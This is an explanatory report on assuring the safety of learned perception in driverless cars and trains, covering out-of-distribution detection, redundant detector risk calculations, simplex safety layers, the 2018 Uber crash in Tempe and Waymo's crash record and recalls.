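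All these methods require engineers to choose a threshold. A strict one rejects more unfamiliar objects but also more ordinary pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues consider it more important in safety-critical systems to reject unfamiliar inputs than to avoid false rejections, although too many false rejections would slow the system down and make operators distrust it. This is reasonable if something safe happens after a rejection. In SMIRK, a rejection means that the car does not brake, so a false rejection leaves the pedestrian dependent on the driver. Engineers therefore have to consider the fallback as well as the detector's accuracy when they choose the threshold.

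The review concludes that out-of-distribution detection will be vital for autonomous systems, but that significant problems must be solved before anyone can guarantee their safety. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "familiar" with "safe". A robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings may raise an alarm under a black ceiling, even though ceiling colour is irrelevant to its task. An object that looks like the training data but means something different is much harder to detect.

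Hodge and colleagues also find the evidence limited. Researchers have tested most methods on small or medium-sized data sets, and very few papers report how long the calculation takes, let alone the longest it could take. Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar objects the testers choose. SMIRK's check rejected every cube and pyramid, but this is little help in predicting what it would do with a deer. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the hazards of the whole system to set a numerical requirement for the detector itself, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of correct ones.

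### Weather, stickers and deliberate attacks

SMIRK's operational design domain excludes rain, fog and darkness, which change the whole image, but a car has to detect when it is leaving that domain. The early version of the autoencoder, which processed the whole image, showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog even though it could not reject shapes. A complete system would probably need one check for the scene and another for the object.

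Another approach is to measure the weather directly, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do for a self-parking car's obstacle detector in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They combine measurements of rain, fog and light with what the developers know about the data and the network to calculate a running estimate of how far the car can trust the detector. Such an estimate can warn of conditions the developers anticipated, but it does not recognise an unusual pedestrian on a clear day.

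Much smaller changes can also mislead a network if someone chooses them deliberately. One explanation is that a neuron adds up a great many inputs. Suppose an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight wᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative. The neuron's sum then grows by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

A colour image from SMIRK's camera contains about 1.08 million numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and an attacker changes each number by a single brightness step out of 256 (about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1), the weighted sum grows by more than 4, which may be enough to reverse a decision. A person would see no difference. Random noise of the same size would have about a thousandth of the effect because most of the changes would cancel out, so a test with ordinary camera noise gives little information about deliberate attacks.

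An attacker on the street can put a printed pattern on a sign or a vehicle, but cannot adjust every pixel in the camera image. Pavlitska and colleagues assessed such threats to camera-based driving systems by combining the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's security standard. The threat analysis rates each attack by its impact and feasibility.

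| Attack | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a sticker on a vehicle so that the network sees an empty road | Medium, since the attacker has to get close | High |
| Placing a specially made object in the scene | Medium, for the same reason | High |
| Adding manipulated images to the training data | High | High |
| Changing the scene rapidly, for example with flickering lights, to slow the network down | Medium | Medium |

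The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on recorded attacks. The ratings are most useful for showing where safety and security overlap. Poor robustness makes a network vulnerable to both chance changes and attackers, so the same improvement may help against both. In this assessment, implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, matter more for security than for safety because an attacker could produce them on purpose.

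Pavlitska and colleagues recommend training on manipulated images, monitoring the training data for tampering and combining the camera with other sensors. Because ISO 21448 excludes attacks, SMIRK's safety case does not cover them and lists them as a subject for later work.

### Braking systems on the market

Production cars also have to brake for people at night, many of whom wear clothing meant to make them visible. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published night-time tests of three 2023 models. Each car drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore various outfits, some with reflective material. The Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 88% of the runs and the Honda CR-V in 84%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run.

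The large gap between the cars suggests that the task is feasible and that the design of the system matters a great deal. Only the makers could say whether a network failed to recognise the reflective clothing, as SMIRK's autoencoder probably failed with the construction worker, or whether the camera or conventional software was at fault. Liability may be one reason why the makers disclose so little. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility for SMIRK, even though it exists only in a simulator, and the researchers had to remove most of the record of who had contributed what.

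US regulators have so far approached the problem through performance tests. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued its braking rule, FMVSS 127, in 2024, it gave carmakers until September 2029 to equip all new cars and light trucks with automatic emergency braking. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 miles per hour. The rule does not require a safety case for a learned component, so a car could comply even if nobody outside the company had seen its network's training data.

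## Obstacle detection for driverless trains: building a safe function from unreliable detectors

Driverless metros have run for decades on tracks that tunnels, fences and platform doors keep clear. Most other railway lines are open, and a train may meet a car on a level crossing, a fallen tree or a child on the rails. The driver watches for these obstacles, so a train without a driver needs a system that does the same. Conventional signalling normally detects only trains, and it keeps them apart by letting each one proceed only onto track that no other train occupies.

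Railways grade automation from 0 to 4. *Safe.trAIn*, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS's account of a German project on driverless regional trains, explains the upper grades. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stops with a driver on board. At grade 3, an attendant replaces the driver, and at grade 4 there is no driving staff on board. From grade 3 upwards, a machine has to watch the track.

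Trains cannot steer, so braking is nearly always the right response to an obstacle. In this respect, they are easier to protect than aircraft or cars. Engineers can therefore install several imperfect detectors and stop the train whenever any of them reports an obstacle. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often all the detectors miss the same obstacle.

### Braking distances and human drivers

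Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so trains take a long way to stop. A vehicle that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

A train that slows at 1 metre per second squared needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h and 990 metres from 160 km/h. A car that slows at 8 metres per second squared needs only 70 metres from 120 km/h. The safe.trAIn project therefore aimed for a detection range of 600 metres, according to *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, a report by the certification company TÜV NORD on its part in the project. At that distance, a person half a metre wide covers about three pixels in a camera image that is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees.

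Human drivers often cannot see that far either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects published measurements, some of which appear below.

| Obstacle | Median distance at which drivers noticed it | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Car | 300 m | German field experiments |
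| Person in ordinary clothes | 240 m | German field experiments |
| Car or person at night | Under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | Japanese accident statistics |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | Japanese accident statistics |

Many collisions are therefore unavoidable by the time the driver sees the obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in one European region between 2022 and 2024, which found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% across all conditions. A machine that performed as well as a driver could still fail to avoid most collisions.

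### European approval rules and their gaps

Under EU rules, a company can justify the risk of a new railway system by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already proven in service, or estimating the risk explicitly. Tagiew and Balaji, of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, favour comparison, with the human driver as the reference. They consider a colour camera similar enough to the human eye, since the regulation requires similar, not identical, functions and interfaces. A detector that uses other sensors would need further justification.

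The comparison needs figures for human performance, which are scarce because railway operators are reluctant to publish accident records. The centre therefore commissioned experiments in two simulators, in which 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. The data set records the time and distance of 711 reactions. But neither the project report nor the cleaned data includes the number of cubes the drivers overlooked, and a detector's safety target depends above all on that number.

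In *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, Braband is less hopeful about comparison and expects many hazards to need an explicit risk analysis, because no codes of practice or reference systems exist for them.

The technical standards have gaps too. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, point out that EN 50126, the standard for safety over a railway system's whole life, does not cover the development of learned models. The newer software standard EN 50716 discusses them only in general terms, in an annex. EN 50129, which covers electronic signalling systems, lets engineers count on redundancy only against random hardware faults, such as a broken circuit. A network's failure to detect a certain kind of obstacle is not such a fault, so the standard does not let engineers count a second network as protection against it.

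### The Bremen risk assessment

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated whether redundancy could nevertheless make camera-based detection safe enough. They considered driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h on open track, and based their argument on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that accepts imperfect learning as a possible cause of failure.

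The hazard they analysed is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. They required this to happen less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the limit for SIL 3, which is the second-strictest safety level. They justified this choice by noting that a collision involving a freight train endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train.

Their design has six channels, each with its own camera and processor, arranged in three modules of two:

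1. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, without learning. Two differently trained networks are an alternative.
2. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. If both report one at different distances, the module passes on the shorter distance. If the channels keep disagreeing, it also reports a fault.
3. A final voter compares the three modules and brakes the train unless they all agree that the track is clear.

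The train therefore runs into a visible obstacle only if all six channels miss it, apart from faults in the voters. Gleirscher and colleagues took error rates from published reports, which suggest that neither conventional nor learned image classification gets below 2%. In their main example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

One module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

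All three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice a day. The hazard rate is then

(2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit requires. They calculated the hazard rate of a single module with a Markov model, which follows the data through cameras, perception software, communication links and voters and assigns each step a probability of failure. Faults outside the perception software made almost no difference. They report a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for the module, but their own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Both figures are far above the limit, and the error does not affect the final result.

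The calculation covers only missed obstacles. Because the train brakes when any of the six channels raises an alarm, their false alarms add up. If each channel raised one false alarm per 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### Testing for kinds of obstacle the network overlooks

A developer of a real system would have to replace the assumed 4% with a measured value. This is relatively easy, since detecting 75 independent obstacles without a miss is enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4%. Gleirscher and colleagues also want to find out whether there is a whole kind of obstacle that the network never recognises.

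They propose to divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output along the way. Testers then draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every group has come up at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the question of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons. If group i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

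E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx

For 100 equally common groups, this gives about 519 draws. The testers then suppose that the network overlooks one more group, which is drawn with probability p. They calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an image from that group, and keep drawing until they reach that number. If no image from it appears, they conclude that the original groups are complete.

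Like failure-free testing, the method needs a very large number of independent images to rule out a very rare group. The database must also contain unusual obstacles in realistic proportions. If nobody has photographed a certain kind of obstacle on a track, drawing more images from the database will not reveal it.

### Independent errors and common causes

Six mediocre channels reach 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ only because the calculation treats their errors as independent. A simpler case shows how much depends on this. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as fog, which affects both at once. The probability that both miss an obstacle is then roughly

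0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

or about one in 900. A third detector with the same weakness improves this only to about one in 1,000, whereas three independent detectors would reach one in a million. Once detectors share a cause of failure, adding more of them achieves very little.

The same reasoning applies to the Bremen design. If a tenth of each module's misses were common to all three, the hazard rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 100 times the limit. The design would stay within the limit only if no more than about one in 1,300 of each module's misses were common to all three.

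Gleirscher and colleagues treat bad weather separately, as a common cause of failure. In dense fog, successive images look identical and contain no distinct shapes, while snow or a sandstorm can look like random noise. They expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train. Thinner fog is harder to handle because it may hide a person 500 metres away while the nearer track remains clearly visible.

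Networks trained on similar data have a further common cause, which is that some obstacles are simply harder to recognise than others. Let q be the probability that a network misses a particular obstacle, which varies from one obstacle to the next. Even if two such networks err independently on each obstacle, the probability that both miss a random one is the average of q²:

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

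Suppose the networks never miss the easy 90% of obstacles and each independently misses one in ten of the hard ones. Each then misses 1% of all obstacles, but both miss the same obstacle once in 1,000, rather than the once in 10,000 obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Training one network again from different random weights would not remove this effect, because a dark figure against a dark embankment is hard for both. Different sensors and methods should help more, since an object that is hard to see may still reflect a laser pulse well.

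Testers can measure dependence between two detectors by counting the obstacles that both miss. Two detectors that each miss 100 of 10,000 independent obstacles would share one miss on average if their errors were independent, so ten shared misses would be strong evidence of dependence. But testing the whole Bremen system this way would take more than 700 million obstacles, because all three modules should miss the same obstacle only about four times in a billion.

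Gleirscher and colleagues propose an indirect test instead. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test could reveal that two channels rely on the same visual feature, but finding no relation is weak evidence that their errors are independent. Two channels may use different parts of a person's outline and still both fail at dusk. The test may also miss a relation because there were too few images to detect it.

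### A verified layer that can override the network

Engineers can also put an unreliable detector in a "safety cage", as Borg and colleagues recommended to car makers. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems, is one such design. In it, a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

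Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for perception, which some of them had developed earlier for cars. Its safety layer uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

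y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this the engineers calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the safety layer has detected, the safety layer stops the car.

The earlier version brakes unnecessarily for obstacles beside the car's path. The 2026 proposal adds two links. The first sends the obstacle's position from the safety layer to the driving software so that it can plan a new path, and the safety layer brakes only if the new plan is still unsafe. The second sends the network's own output for the position of the lane markings to the safety layer, which uses it to assess whether an obstacle is in the car's lane.

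Safety standards normally forbid the second link, since a mistake by the network could then disable the protection against its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed output is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function uses the other's output. They rule out any output that obstacle detection relies on, because a single fault in it could cause errors in both layers.

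They tested the second link in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. Each version drove ten times in each situation.

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 runs |
| Earlier safety layer | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 1 run |
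| Safety layer with lane positions | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 7 runs |

They tested the first link in a different simulator, with driving software that could accept the safety layer's corrections. The car got past the obstacle and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested the two links together.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the sensors work and that the lane positions are correct. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new version is riskier than the earlier one if both lane and obstacle detection fail, but it is still no riskier than the network alone. Their definition of independence also leaves out common causes of failure. In their experiment, one network produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so poor input could well corrupt both at once.

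A train would need the corresponding information about tracks, because it should not brake for a person on the next platform. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in safe.trAIn that marks which pixels of the camera image belong to the track. If a safety layer ignored everything outside those pixels, an error in this network could cancel a correct alarm.

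Distance is a more serious problem for trains. For example, if k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the lidar would be guaranteed to detect anything taller than 0.7 metres at 50 metres. At 600 metres, the guarantee would cover only objects taller than 6.2 metres. Such a verified layer therefore suits slow movements in depots much better than running at full speed.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) reports simulations of a train that uses a neural network to recognise signals, a task related to obstacle detection. With the network alone, the train was safe in every run, but only because it kept stopping at stop signals that did not exist and never got far enough to recognise a real one. The train made progress once the researchers added a safety shield, an override that has a record of where signals should be and stops the train if the network finds none there.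 However, the train was then safe in only 63% to 83% of runs, depending on how the researchers applied a further check on the network's detections.

### Driverless train projects in 2025 and 2026

The safe.trAIn project, which ended in March 2025, tried to produce a complete safety argument for a driverless regional train. Zeller (2025) presented its results for Siemens in *safe.trAIn*. The design combines different methods and sensors, which should make the detectors less likely to fail from a common cause. One lidar detector uses no learning, while learned detectors process lidar and camera data. The system compares their detections with a map and also monitors for unfamiliar objects.

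The project's target was to miss no more than 1% of obstacles, which it considered as good as a human driver. About 300 independent test cases without a miss would be enough to show this. However, the target is much weaker than the Bremen limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. If a train meets two obstacles a day, a 1% miss rate exceeds that limit by a factor of more than 8,000. It meets the limit only if the train encounters an obstacle no more than once in 100,000 hours. Zeller notes that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so the frequency of obstacles on real lines matters as much to the safety argument as the quality of the detector.

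TÜV NORD concluded that the system did not reach the required range of 600 metres and that the evidence was less mature than for conventional software. It considered the approach suitable in principle, but wanted more thorough proof that the safety measures work. Nobody had assessed the training tools, although a fault in them can cause errors in the network that are hard to discover. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the project also could not show that it had dealt with rare situations, the difference between simulated and real images, or changes in the data over time.

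A second German project, AutomatedTrain, tested driverless train technology on real track. *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from the rail industry's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes the results. At Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, a regional train drove itself from a siding to its first platform at up to 40 km/h and reacted to obstacles on the way. On the Stuttgart suburban network, another train carried an obstacle detector in shadow mode, so it processed real scenes but did not control the train.

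The partners presented the project in Berlin on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Siemens Mobility says in its announcement of the same title that the project shows fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The demonstration supports this only for low speeds. At 40 km/h, a train that slows at 1 metre per second squared stops within about 62 metres, a tenth of the range that safe.trAIn needed. It is also unclear how much of the obstacle detection is learned, since Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain environment sensor system* describes the recorded data as a basis for future AI functions.

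The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined AutomatedTrain's architecture and requirements. Its assessment covers the early phases of development, which define what the system should do, and does not approve the system to carry passengers without a driver. Siemens Mobility describes the project as groundwork for standards and later approval.

Other projects also keep a person involved or limit where the train can go. Deine Bahn's *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) reports that in ARTE, Alstom and two research partners equipped existing trains to recognise signals and obstacles on lines without modern digital signalling, and also developed remote control. RemODtrAIn, which builds on safe.trAIn and AutomatedTrain, is developing remote control for trains in depots. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle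 Detection* (2025) describes the project's learned detector as a support system. Depots are a sensible place to start because trains move slowly there and a missed obstacle is less likely to be fatal.

No safety standard yet covers learned perception for faster trains on open lines. The German standards body DIN helped write two specifications during the safe.trAIn project, as Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe.trAIn*. One defines terms for AI in railways, and the other sets out how to describe the conditions in which a system may operate. Neither gives a permitted miss rate or a method for proving that two detectors err independently.

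European work is at a similar stage. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's rail research programme, identifies safety requirements for the main modules of an automated train and lists open questions. The design team still has to add these requirements to the system specification, and the safety analysts did not know whether anyone had planned or funded that work.

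## Driverless taxis: a good average record and rare situations

Driverless taxis already carry passengers through city traffic in the United States, whereas railways do not yet rely on learned detectors alone to watch an open line. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

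The same cars have driven on while school buses were still signalling them to stop, and have entered closed construction zones at speed. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways. These failures are compatible with the good record because an average over hundreds of millions of miles mostly reflects everyday situations.

### The learned parts of the system

Waymo keeps much of its design confidential, but its research releases show where it uses supervised learning. The company has published camera and lidar recordings in which people drew boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, the usual training data for a detector. It has also published recorded paths of road users for training networks that predict motion. People don't have to label these paths by hand, because the correct prediction is where each road user went in the next few seconds.

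*ChauffeurNet*, a 2018 paper by Waymo researchers, applies the same idea to a decision function. The researchers trained a network to imitate about 30 million recorded examples of human driving. Imitation alone was not good enough, partly because good drivers rarely get into trouble and so provide few examples of getting out of it. The researchers had to add artificial examples of collisions and of cars leaving the road. These publications do not specify which networks run in today's taxis.

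The taxis also depend on people and conventional engineering. A car in an unusual situation can send a remote employee a request for information, and the company decides which roads the cars may use and in what weather. The crash record therefore measures the whole service and can't be credited to the networks alone.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which traces in unusual detail how a perception error led to her death.

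The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lighting. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

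| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
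| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But after nearly every change of class, the software had only one position for her, which was not enough to calculate a speed, so it assumed that she was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to give her a history, the software predicted her path wrongly because it assumed a goal typical of vehicles and bicycles, which usually travel along a lane, while she was walking across it. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the crash, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to do so.

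Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it had only a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, and it could use that speed only if it classified them as a pedestrian without interruption.

### Perception errors and design choices

The unstable classification was a perception error, and most likely a learned component made it. The NTSB regards such errors as normal in a system under development. Uber's engineers, however, had made several choices that left the car dependent on correct classification and removed the protection against mistakes:

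- **Tracking.** Software that kept the earlier positions could have measured the woman's sideways motion whatever class it assigned to her.
- **Delayed braking.** If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software held back the brakes for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act.
- **No braking to soften an impact.** After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently.
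- **No second system.** Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

A rough calculation shows how much the braking rules mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.4 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at

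√(19.3² − 2 · 7 · 22.4) ≈ 7.7 metres per second

or 17 mph, instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have been doing about 35 mph. The discarded positions probably did more harm than the one-second delay, since they used up the time in which moderate braking would have worked.

Volvo later simulated its own system in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but a British test on a closed track gave a similar result with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

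The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for removing the second employee from each car five months before the crash and for rarely reviewing recordings of its operators.

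Uber's record before the crash had not looked alarming. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. By the 3/n rule from the first section, 50,000 trips without a death show at 95% confidence only that fewer than one trip in about 17,000 is fatal. Uber knew that people sometimes cross the road outside marked crossings, because its operator training covered this, but its engineers had not designed the software for it.

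### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet without any deaths needs to cover

ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is feasible only because society tolerates a fairly high risk on the road. At an average speed of 30 mph, the US rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 300 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures.

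Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to this distance, but 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused the crash, because the US average counts deaths regardless of fault. Waymo's site counts deaths and serious injuries together. The US average also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor standard for taxis on city streets.

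Matching the human average would be a modest achievement. Showing that a fleet has 80% fewer deaths takes five times the distance needed to show that it matches the average, or almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would occur in about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Injuries are far more common, so the evidence on them builds up sooner. Waymo's taxis are involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the percentage and number of crashes avoided, which Waymo publishes.

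| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, at a junction between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the human figure is treated as exact, 183 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 79% to 85%. The three crashes with serious injury or death leave a wider range, from about 85% to 99%. At the average US rate, there would be only about three deaths over the whole distance, so even a count of zero would barely distinguish the taxis from average drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths statistically.

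### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The result depends as much on the estimate for human drivers as on the taxis' record. Waymo's researchers start with police-recorded crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the road types the comparison covers, which do not include freeways.

The comparisons with human drivers count vehicles in crashes, since counting crashes would make human drivers look too safe. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A taxi company knows only its own cars' mileage, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure.

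Next, the researchers give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because crash rates vary considerably within a city. Finally, they correct for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. This correction raises the figure for human drivers by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

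The taxis have 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of this gap comes from the benchmark, which is estimated at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The taxis' rates are closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. An error in the mileage or in the weighting of districts could therefore shift a city's percentage considerably.

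The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. This is the right comparison for measuring how the taxis have changed the number of crashes, but it doesn't show that they drive better than sober, attentive people, for whom nobody has reliable mileage figures. Waymo has not adjusted for the time of day, although more crashes per mile happen late at night.

An analysis of insurance claims partly answers the objection about old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles the taxis led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has welcomed Waymo's release of detailed data as a basis for independent research, but he did not vouch for the 82% figure in his comment. Waymo's staff have published their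 method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the crash reports and mileage to repeat the calculation.

Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the taxis would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes. There is strong evidence that they have prevented injuries on ordinary city streets.

### School buses, floods and closed freeways

An average can hide a serious weakness if it shows up only in rare situations. Suppose the car always mishandles a situation that arises once in a million miles, and one in 50 of these mistakes injures somebody. Over Waymo's total distance, this would cause about five of the 183 injury crashes. Removing the weakness completely would improve the headline figure by only about half a percentage point.

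Since December 2025, Waymo has issued at least five recalls over such situations. A recall of a driverless taxi usually means a software update or a limit on where it may drive.

| Recall | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus still signals traffic to stop | Software update; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| Spring 2026 | Driving into a flooded section of road | Stricter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure |
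| June 2026 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways | Software update, after which further incidents occurred |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy still in development |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand | Software update, completed before the recall |

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus but drove on while these signals were still showing. The cars had evidently detected the need to stop, so the fault may lie more in the decision about when to continue than in perception. Waymo also mentions features meant to keep the taxis from holding up priority vehicles, and these features may have contributed.

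Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The update clearly did not solve the problem, but it may have helped somewhat, since the fleet has grown and people may now report such incidents more readily.

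The American Bazaar (2026) reports 13 cases in which Waymo taxis entered closed freeway sections, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. According to the article, the software either failed to detect the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception error and the second a decision error. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to a third-party recall listing, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, the software update began on 16 June and the taxis returned to freeways on 25 June.

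The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three were apparently those in which cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another taxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents.

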